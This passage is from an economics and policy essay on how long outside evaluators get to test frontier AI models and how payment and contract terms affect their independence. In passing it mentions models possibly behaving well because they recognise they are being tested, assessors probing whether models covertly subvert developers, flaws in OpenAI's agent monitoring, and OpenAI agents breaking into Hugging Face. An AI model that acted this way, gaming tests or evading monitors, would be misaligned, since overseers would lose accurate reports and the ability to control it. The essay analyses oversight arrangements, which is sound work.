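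Halving the daily cost of delay lengthens the test by about seven days, exactly as much as doubling the developer's share of the harm. Measures that reduce the cost of delay can therefore lengthen testing as much as tougher liability, and developers are less likely to oppose them.

A slower evaluator does not necessarily get more time. If k falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the developer that bears a fifth of the harm still chooses 14 days, but the chance of finding the flaw drops from 75% to 50%.

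Evaluators also need time to connect their tools and adapt their tests before they can find anything. If the developer counts only a fifth of the harm, testing is worth about $16 million to it after subtracting the cost of the testing delay. The developer is then better off skipping the test if set-up delays the release by more than 16 days. If it counted all the harm, the test would be worth doing even after 160 days of set-up.

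The formula leaves out several factors that could change these results. One is the loss to users when a useful product arrives late. If that loss were $3 million a day on top of the developer's $1 million, the best test for everyone would last 16 days rather than 30, close to the developer's 14. The daily cost of delay may also jump when a competitor is about to launch, and if the competitor's model has the same flaw, testing only one of the two prevents less harm. The formula also assumes a single flaw that the developer can fix immediately and at no cost.

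Finally, the formula assumes that the developer and everyone else agree on the expected harm. If they disagree, making the developer pay for all the damage no longer guarantees a long enough test. A developer that estimates the expected harm at $50 million instead of $200 million will test for 16 days rather than 30, even if it expects to pay for all the damage.

### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

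*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an economics preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), examines this kind of disagreement. Testing in their model means a limited release to real users rather than laboratory work. A single developer can sell its product to some users in a first period, see what harm follows, and decide in a second period whether to sell it to everyone. Adding test users improves the chance of learning something, with diminishing returns, but also increases the harm done during the test.

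A small example shows why a developer skips tests that a planner acting for society would carry out. In it, 100 households would each pay 10 for the product, and each user imposes an expected harm of h on every household and on the developer. Each additional sale earns the developer 10 and exposes it to an expected harm of h, so it releases to everyone at once if h is no more than 10. The planner also counts the harm to all 100 households, so it would release at once only if h were below 10/101, or about 0.1. When h is between 0.1 and 10, the developer releases to everyone at once, while the planner would test first. A developer unaffected by the harm never has a reason to test for it.

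At higher levels of harm, both the developer and the planner would test, but the developer would generally test on more people because it ignores most of the harm that test users cause to others. Developers in this model therefore skip some tests they should run and make others too large.

The standard economic remedy is a tax equal to the harm done. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this would work if the developer and regulator held the same beliefs. But an optimistic developer expects to owe little tax and releases too early. Limited liability weakens the tax further, since a company has little reason to consider damage beyond what it can be made to pay.

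A regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But to produce the right amount of testing, the charge also has to correct for the developer's beliefs, which only the developer knows. The correct charge would be higher for optimists than for pessimists, so every developer would have a reason to claim to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator control release directly. It first either permits full release or limits the product to a set number of test users. After seeing the test results, it allows wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because it sets the number of users itself. A tax could have the same effect if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the plan, but such a tax would hardly differ from a rule.

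In the model, this procedure gives the best possible result, judged by the regulator's estimate of the harm. If the regulator is too pessimistic, it will block products that would do more good than harm. In an earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles 2023, revised September 2024), developers also decide how novel to make the product, and testing plus approval no longer guarantees the best result. None of the versions includes a rival developer, so they leave out the pressure to launch first.

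For frontier models, I would add two more limits, both about the kind of harm.

 

In the model, harm grows in proportion to the number of users. That fits a problem like misinformation better than a flaw that would let one malicious person do enormous damage. With such a flaw, vetting the test users matters more than limiting their number. The second stage also requires that the developer can still withdraw the product. If the developer has published the AI model's weights, the files needed to run it, the regulator can't act on anything it learns from a trial release, and searching for flaws before release is the only useful kind of testing.

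### How much time evaluators have had

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Some of the model's concerning capabilities were found only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), which draws on the same reporting. If so, the formula above overestimates how much short tests find, because it assumes that testers have the same chance each week of finding a flaw they haven't yet found.

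Outside evaluators had little access to new models in this period. A 2024 review, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. The only recent case it found was Google DeepMind sharing a model with UK AISI, apparently with the safety training in place and without permission to retrain it. The later complaints about short testing windows therefore date from a time when more outsiders had access.

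In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its own tests of GPT-4o, run under its safety framework, into one week to meet a May launch date. The article doesn't identify any test that OpenAI dropped, but staff warned the internal review group that it would have little time to assess the risk scores. A member of the team that ran the tests said that a week was enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been squeezed and that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future.

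Compressing the GPT-4o tests also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, because the team held rehearsals in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model arrived. The team also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A fallback like this makes a bad result much less expensive for the developer, and so easier to act on.

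METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025. This left little time for testing, and the checkpoint was an earlier version than the one the public got.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, citing eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested for it. One concern listed by The Decoder involves fine-tuning tests, in which testers retrain a model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI had committed to running these tests for misuse in areas like biological weapons, but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but not of any newer model.

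OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It also said there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. Automation is a fair answer for question-and-answer tests, which a computer can run overnight, but a weaker one for fine-tuning, which needs custom data and outside experts.

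METR also tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had tested them in a relatively short time and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI's system card for the two models says the company's Safety Advisory Group judged that neither reached the "High" threshold in any of the three risk categories it tracks. METR's caution does not overturn that judgement, which rested on OpenAI's own evaluations, but it does mean that METR's scores could not confirm an upper limit on what the models could do.

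Anthropic has also given outside evaluators little time. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with the latter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Investigating that possibility takes new experiments, which evaluators can rarely design and run in a few days.

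Evaluators have disclosed similar testing windows for 2026 models. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and did not systematically attack its safeguards in that time. It had only a few days with GPT-6 Astra and narrowed its tests.

In August 2026, OpenAI postponed the release of Astra over concerns that hackers could use the model to overwhelm human defenders, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and the rollout began in September. OpenAI bore the cost of the delay, but SecureBio still had only days to test the model. A delay gives an outside evaluator more time only if the developer provides access to the model during that time.

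After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. Their visit is much cited, but it does not belong in this record because they were investigating an incident, not testing a model before release. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and returned twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Pre-release evaluators who have to read thousands of agent records in a week are also tempted to delegate the work to AI.

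Longer arrangements are beginning to appear. In November 2026 OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organisations, one of which, Apollo, will work within the company for four months. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which employees the assessors may speak to. Because of these terms, the assessment may reveal less than one would expect from four months of work.

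The most common comparison, between GPT-4 and o3, probably overstates how much testing time has shrunk. It sets six months of testing by the developer against a few days with an outside evaluator, and much of the six months may have overlapped with other work on the model. The evidence that outside evaluators get little time is stronger, because it comes from evaluators and system cards as well as anonymous sources. In most of these cases, evaluators ran the tests they already had and left out work that needed more time, such as fine-tuning the model, building better scaffolds and making sustained attacks on the safeguards.

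### What the EU Code of Practice expects

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the main published standard for how much time evaluators should get. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign the code commit to giving external evaluators appropriate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, along with adequate staffing and other resources. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't spell out what any of these means in practice.

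The code is more specific about time, giving a figure of at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues describe this in one place as what the code considers appropriate and in another as a requirement, so it is safer to read the figure as an example of adequate time than as a fixed legal minimum. The one-week windows for the Claude models were about a quarter of that length.

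Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, using public benchmarks and existing prompts. They generally can't build new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. A longer window allows all of this, but it takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator's results no longer describe the version that is released.

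Time is also more useful when combined with other kinds of access. An evaluator with a week is unlikely to read a large set of technical documents, so providing plenty of information helps less than it seems if the developer allows little time. Some kinds of access can partly make up for a short window. For example, if evaluators can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, they need fewer runs to get a precise result. In the test-length model, this amounts to a higher k. Charnock and colleagues caution that one kind of access cannot fully replace another, since some hidden behaviours are very hard to find without looking inside the model, however long the evaluator has.

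Twenty business days are four weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the median time that a leading model stays in front at roughly seven weeks in 2026. A developer that waits four weeks while its rivals do not could lose more than half of its time in the lead. If every developer waits four weeks, each release moves back by the same amount and the typical lead stays at about seven weeks. A developer therefore loses much less from a four-week test when its rivals do one too.

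In the test-length model, with the figures in the table, a developer would voluntarily delay a release for the code's 28 days only if it bore about 82% of the harm from a missed flaw.

### Ways to reduce the delay or share it

The simplest way to reduce delay is to start testing before the model is finished. OpenAI says it already gives outside testers early checkpoints and some of its own evaluation results. Ten days of testing add no delay if they run alongside the developer's other preparations. A developer that bears a twentieth of the harm would not wait even a day for a test, but it has no reason to refuse ten days of testing that don't delay release, and those ten days give a 63% chance of finding the flaw.

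Early access doesn't always make the test longer, however. The developer that bears a fifth of the harm would still stop after 14 days of testing. Its delay would fall from 14 days to four, and the chance of finding the flaw would stay at 75%. If early access is meant to produce more thorough testing and not just an earlier launch, the agreement has to require it.

Testing an early checkpoint can also miss problems introduced by later training. The Decoder quotes a former OpenAI employee who calls it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of final models, while OpenAI maintains that the two are nearly identical. Both could be right about different releases. If changes after the checkpoint account for a quarter of the expected harm, even unlimited testing of the checkpoint leaves $50 million of the original $200 million untouched. A sensible compromise is to do the slow work on the checkpoint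 and then repeat a small set of tests on the final version. The developer could also state in writing whether its own results for the final version contradict the evaluator's findings. OpenAI has already given METR a similar statement about its internal results.

With standing access, the evaluator keeps its accounts, contracts and secure workspace between releases, so testing can start on the day a new model arrives. In a 20-day window, an evaluator that spends ten days on set-up has a 63% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 86% if it can start at once. The preparation is substantial. AI Lab Watch estimated that the work behind a suite of dangerous-capability tests took roughly 10,000 hours, and Anthropic has said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support from its own staff. Standing access allows this work to be done before the developer is in a hurry,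 but someone has to pay for it in the months when there is no model to test.

Staged release lets the developer earn some revenue while testing continues, so the delay costs it less. Users without access bear part of the delay. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real example of the limited trial in their model. Staged release can work well if the first users are carefully chosen and the developer can shut off access. But early users, and anyone they might harm, are exposed to a model that has not been fully tested. Commercial pressure also builds once customers rely on the product, so the conditions for moving to the next stage should be settled before the first begins.

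A fixed testing window for all developers removes the penalty for waiting while rivals release their models. Suppose $600,000 of the $1 million daily cost of delay is business lost to rivals, and this loss disappears when rivals must wait too. The developer that bears a fifth of the harm would then choose 23 days of testing instead of 14, and the one that bears a twentieth would choose nine instead of none. The effect is weaker if the rule doesn't cover some competitors, for instance because they are based in another country or publish their models openly.

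It matters a great deal whether the fixed period is a minimum for the evaluator or a deadline. Experience with drug regulation suggests that deadlines can be risky. Since the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for reviewing new drugs, introduced along with fees from drug companies. In a 2008 study, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before these deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. The researchers have since corrected their data and the FDA disputed the finding, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison also can't fully rule out that the drugs approved near deadlines were riskier to begin with, because difficult applications may take longer to review.

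Even so, the concern also applies to AI testing. An evaluator that runs out of time before it reaches a conclusion will be under pressure to report what it has, and the developer may treat the lack of a bad result as a good one. A minimum window reduces that pressure, especially if the evaluator can get an extension when the developer delivers the model late, replaces it halfway through or leaves on a safeguard that spoils the tests. The developer would then bear any delay it causes.

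The same minimum need not apply to every release. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for minor updates and models that pose little risk, and much deeper access for models with a large jump in capabilities. Testing time could vary in the same way, from a few days for a small update to four weeks or more for a model with a new dangerous capability. But someone has to classify the model before testing starts, and the developer knows the most about the model and has the most to gain from a short test.

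## When the developer pays: fees, credits and contract terms

A longer test costs the evaluator more in salaries. The developer is the obvious one to pay, since it wants the result and usually has far more money than anyone else involved. But the form of payment and the contract terms can affect how thoroughly an evaluator works and how freely it reports, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

### Forms of payment

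Under a fixed fee, the evaluator agrees a price for the whole test in advance and keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Suppose it charges $220,000 for the four-week evaluation budgeted earlier, which had direct costs of $193,500, leaving a profit of $26,500. If it reads only half of the agent records, it saves $9,000 and raises its profit by about a third. If the developer delivers a new checkpoint halfway through, repeating the agent tasks and the review costs $60,000, which turns the profit into a loss of $33,500. The evaluator then has a strong reason to accept the old results as close enough instead of repeating the work. A contract can prevent this by setting a price for each additional version.

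An hourly fee makes the developer pay for repeated work. It also lets the evaluator gain by taking longer, so the usual response is to cap the hours. A tight cap works much like a fixed fee. For frontier models, padding the bill is probably a minor worry. An extra eight-hour day for four people at $200 an hour costs $6,400, which hardly matters to a developer that loses $1 million for each day of delay. That developer will press the evaluator to finish quickly, whatever the evaluator charges.

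A retainer is a regular payment that keeps an evaluator available between releases. It could fund the standing access that shortens set-up, and it gives the evaluator enough certainty to hire people. But the developer could cancel it, and an evaluator with annual costs of $2 million and a $1.2 million retainer from one developer would then lose 60% of its budget. Tech Policy Press lists over-reliance on regular contracts from a single AI company among the threats to an assessor's independence. A year's notice of cancellation would at least give the evaluator time to find other income.

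Compute credits can't pay salaries, and the evaluator can usually spend them only on the developer's own models. The amount can also affect the result. With $50,000 of credits, the evaluator in the four-week budget could afford 10 million tokens a run but not 100 million, so the developer has in practice chosen the weaker test, perhaps without realising it. An agreement could instead promise enough tokens for each run to continue until the model's performance stops improving.

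A developer's grant for building a new test puts less pressure on findings than a fee for testing a particular model, because there are no results yet to influence. But the grant can influence which subjects get tested. A developer with strong biology safeguards might prefer to fund a biology benchmark over a test of whether its agents stay within their instructions. If the developer also sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, deliberately or by accident. The evaluator can protect the test by owning it, keeping some questions secret and remaining free to use it on competitors' models.

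The most direct conflict arises when an evaluator's income depends on the developer's success. Tech Policy Press mentions equity stakes and bonuses linked to an AI company's financial performance. Equity is a likely problem because some qualified evaluators come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their shares for some time. If one of them holds $2 million in shares of the developer, a report that lowers the company's value by 1% costs that person $20,000. A neutral fee paid to the evaluating organisation does not change that person's financial stake.

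### Pressure on evaluators that take no money

An evaluator that refuses payment still needs the developer to give it access to the model. Suppose a nonprofit values each test of a developer's models at $1 million, after covering its own costs with donations. With a discount factor of 0.90, the tests it hopes to run on later models are worth $9 million to it. If it believes a harsh report carries a 20% chance of losing access, publishing that report has an expected cost of $1.8 million, even though the developer has never paid it. A guarantee of access to the next two models would lower that cost only to about $1.5 million, because most of the value comes from tests of the models after those.

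An evaluator can also see giving in to this pressure as responsible, because softening one report keeps it in a position to catch a worse problem in the next model. A firm that softens a report to keep its fees has no such justification. Access may also attract donors and recruits, so an evaluator that loses it could lose support from people unconnected with the developer.

An evaluator can report flaws in a developer's systems and still be invited back. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and reported several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November, OpenAI announced further work with METR. This is only one case, and OpenAI was under close public scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so dropping a critic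 would have looked especially bad.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring embedded evaluators into the company. Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture as the first in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, which lets them observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff.

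Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. It says it is doing so because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). The company had already proposed such funding in a policy framework in June (The Tribune, *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*).

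Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes this as building capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture's press release describes it as investment in AI safety, which could cover much more. The figure is an expectation, not the price of the contract, and it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's money will go to Accenture. Spread evenly, $1 billion is $200 million a year, enough for more than 600 of the four-week evaluations budgeted earlier. Most of it will presumably pay for permanent staff, new methods and other work that the earlier budget leaves out.

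Accenture's own billion makes most sense if it expects embedded evaluation to become a profitable line of business. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can add other evaluators, which makes each less dependent on the other. But after investing this much, Accenture will need clients, and its main clients will be companies it might have to criticise.

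The two companies also have a much broader commercial relationship. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around its Claude models, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If a critical evaluation made businesses wary of Claude, Accenture could lose consulting work. This conflict of interest would remain even if a government paid for the evaluation.

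Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage, and that knowledge may well help evaluators notice problems that a research laboratory would miss. Separating Faculty from the people who sell Claude services could preserve some of that advantage while reducing the conflict of interest. The separation would have to cover pay and promotion as well as office space, and it would not be easy to arrange because Marc Warner runs Faculty and is also Accenture's chief technology officer.

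Anthropic says that many details of embedded evaluation are unsettled, and that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. It is also in talks with METR about a similar role that METR would fund itself. If both arrangements go ahead, comparing METR's reports with those of the evaluator Anthropic pays would be informative, but only if the two had similar access and examined some of the same questions.

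### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessments focus on training and on models used inside the company, so they can find problems earlier than a test just before release. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement and Apollo's account of its terms at length. *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (Infobae, 2026) and *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) describe further limits.

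| Assessor | Task | Access | Money and credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed questions, models and periods, and employees whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI supplies tools and compute; fee unclear |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training, and help to correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear |
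| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and test its monitoring | Checkpoints and records from one very large training run | Says it takes no funding from AI companies |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are adequate | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Unclear |

Of the four, only METR has a clear position on fees, and its policy does not rule out accepting free compute. OpenAI's support for Apollo is at least partly in kind. It is unclear whether Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce receive fees. OpenAI has a standing offer to compensate assessors, but some decline it, so the offer doesn't show whether these three were paid. Each assessor could state in one line at the front of its report whether it received a fee.

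The four jobs differ in more than access. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work is useful to OpenAI but isn't much of an outside check. METR, by contrast, can set its own priorities within the training run and look for failures that OpenAI hasn't thought of. The scope of METR's second assessment, which covers the monitoring system, was still under discussion in November.

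Apollo's team of six will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Stating the claims in advance makes it harder for either side to change what is being tested after seeing the results. It also means Apollo might notice a serious problem outside the four claims and have no agreed right to pursue it.

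### Staffing and access to information

OpenAI can approve each member of the research team in many of these arrangements, according to Mother Jones. Developers have reason to worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring system, the two outside researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. But a developer with an unlimited veto could reject the researchers most likely to embarrass it. A fair contract would restrict the veto to stated grounds, such as recent work for a competitor, and require the developer to give its reasons in writing.

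OpenAI has agreed not to use its right to withhold information from Apollo merely because the information is unfavourable. But Apollo may not be able to tell whether OpenAI is keeping that promise. Nearly everything about the training of a frontier model is valuable intellectual property, so a developer could usually find a permitted reason to withhold an embarrassing file. The promise would be easier to enforce if a neutral person could look at the file and decide whether it may be withheld.

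Evaluators may misread a good test score if they cannot see the model's training data. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only someone with the training data and evaluation logs can establish whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. Apollo says that a truly independent evaluation needs employee-level access, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide.

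Contracts can also address conflicts of interest among the evaluator's staff. At a minimum, the evaluator could disclose what share of its income comes from the developer, what credits it receives, what other business it does with the developer, and whether anyone on the team holds the developer's shares. If someone can't sell those shares, the evaluator could keep that person off the project.

A cooling-off period bars evaluators from taking a job with a company for a set time after assessing it. Tech Policy Press compares evaluators who take such jobs to regulators who join the firms they once oversaw. A long ban would make it harder to recruit evaluators in a field this small, because many of the most qualified people have worked at a developer or might want to. A year might be a reasonable compromise for those who lead an assessment or write its conclusions, while everyone else would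 have to disclose job talks.

Besides offering jobs to an evaluator's staff, a developer can try to buy the evaluator itself. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it believed it could be more valuable if it stayed independent. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. Still, the prospect of such an offer could matter far more to a privately owned evaluator than any fee, and a cooling-off period that covers only employees would not address it.

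### Redaction, attestation and disputes

In the summer test, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers of the summary could not tell how much was missing. The two nonprofits said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

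Apollo has better terms. It will publish two reports, each with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Outsiders may still be unable to check those conclusions, but they will know where the evidence is incomplete.

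Attestation concerns what employees tell the evaluator. Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that part of the monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for this in the logs if it has access to them. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

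The case for such a rule is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is weak evidence. But the rule works badly when the employee is right and only the company has the proof. Readers can infer from a declined attestation that something is in dispute, but not whether it is trivial or alarming. Letting the evaluator classify the seriousness of the unconfirmed matter without describing it would be an improvement.

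Apollo's main remedy in these disputes is to tell the public that it has been overruled. That puts some pressure on a company as closely scrutinized as OpenAI, but less when public attention is low. A contract could instead send disagreements to an arbitrator with security clearance and a deadline. Without the deadline, a long argument over redactions might delay the report until after the model's release without hurting the developer. If the contract let the evaluator publish its own version whenever the arbitrator missed the deadline, the developer would have a reason to settle quickly.

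### What critics say, and how OpenAI responds

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the November terms give them less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages.

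Limiting evaluators to approved contacts is a particular concern because evaluators often don't know what to ask. Von Arx says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may well deter employees who have complaints about management.

METR had published a proposal in October for the alignment assessment it wanted to carry out. It said that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, which reported the footnote, also objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. (Mother Jones's parent company is suing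 OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) Evaluators that negotiate separately have less bargaining power than they would if they all insisted on the same minimum terms.

OpenAI replies that the access is deep in the areas that matter. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says assessors will get some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may also propose candidates. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

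The lack of standards is a fair explanation for starting small, but a weak one for offering less than Altman had explicitly promised two months earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI instead ties the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may satisfy the accord, and he welcomes them because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and chose credible partners. But he sees them as an apparent retreat from Altman's pledge and hopes the pilot will lead to its fulfilment.

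A dispute in October had already raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's staff could talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

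OpenAI disputed that account. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors, that close work with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety effort, and that it was finalising contracts with them. The two accounts may partly describe the same events, since an employee could break the company's rules on sensitive information while talking to an evaluator. The public evidence doesn't show what the employees shared, whether they had permission, or whether OpenAI treats other breaches as severely.

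Whoever is right, the dismissals could make employees more cautious, and evaluators would then learn less from them. Employees can at least check the approved list in the November agreements to see which conversations are allowed. They would speak more candidly if the contracts also protected them from retaliation for honest answers, and if they could contact an evaluator without their managers knowing.

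### The September open letter

On the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times quotes three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

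Accenture appears to meet the first condition, as a large listed company that Anthropic doesn't control. It doesn't appear to meet the second, because a joint business group and 30,000 trained staff are significant by most standards, although Accenture could argue that its business with Anthropic is small beside its annual revenue of about $70 billion. The third condition depends on how Anthropic calculates the fee. A fixed or hourly fee would satisfy it, as long as neither the contract's renewal nor Accenture's other work with Anthropic depended on a favourable report.

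OpenAI's four assessors also appear to meet the first condition, Goodfire because it turned down the takeover. METR has the strongest claim to meet the second, because it takes no money from AI companies, although David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, but that is not necessarily a commercial connection. Goodfire is the most doubtful case, because it may fail the second condition if its help with training counts as a service to OpenAI separate from the assessment.

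OpenAI's policy against result-dependent pay formally satisfies the third condition. It is less clear whether renewed access counts as an "other reward". If OpenAI invited back only the assessors that had reported favorable results, access would depend on findings just as a bonus would. Outsiders could detect this only after several rounds, by comparing which assessors returned with what they had reported.

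OpenAI's arrangements meet these conditions better overall than Anthropic's. Anthropic promises more access, because its evaluators are supposed to see roughly what employees see and speak to staff directly. An evaluator could meet all three conditions and still see only what the developer chose to show it, while one with full access might hesitate to report its findings if its parent company sold the developer's products.

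### The case for developer-pays

The basic argument for charging developers is that they create the risk and profit from the model. If donors or taxpayers fund the testing, they subsidise a very wealthy industry. Charging the developer also makes a model that needs extensive testing more expensive to release, as it should be. But for now a developer can avoid the bill by not hiring an outside evaluator, so the cost falls on careful companies. The principle works properly only where the law requires outside testing. Even then, a bill of a few hundred thousand dollars would hardly discourage anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

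Developers can also pay quickly. Anthropic named an evaluator six days after Amodei's promise, while a new government programme or joint fund would probably take months to set up. Speed matters when developers release several models a year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the evaluation field needs a viable business model, and fees from developers are the most obvious one. Fees would let evaluators hire permanent staff without waiting for the next grant.

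The best reply to the charge of bias is that evaluators have reputations to protect. Suppose a client is worth $27 million to an evaluator over time, as in the earlier example of repeated dealing, and an honest but damaging report carries a 20% chance of losing that client. Softening the report then saves the evaluator $5.4 million on average. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that someone exposes the softened report, and that the evaluator would then lose all its other clients, each also worth $27 million. If it has one other client, the expected loss from exposure is $2.7 million and softening is still profitable, but if it has three, the expected loss is $8.1 million and an honest report is more profitable.

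The result depends heavily on the chance of exposure. If it falls from 10% to 2%, the evaluator needs more than ten other clients before honesty is more profitable, and there are few frontier developers who could be clients. Redactions, short reports and restricted access make exposure less likely, so contract terms help determine whether reputation has any effect on the evaluator's honesty. The argument also assumes that clients want an honest evaluator. Some may prefer a lenient one, in which case a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

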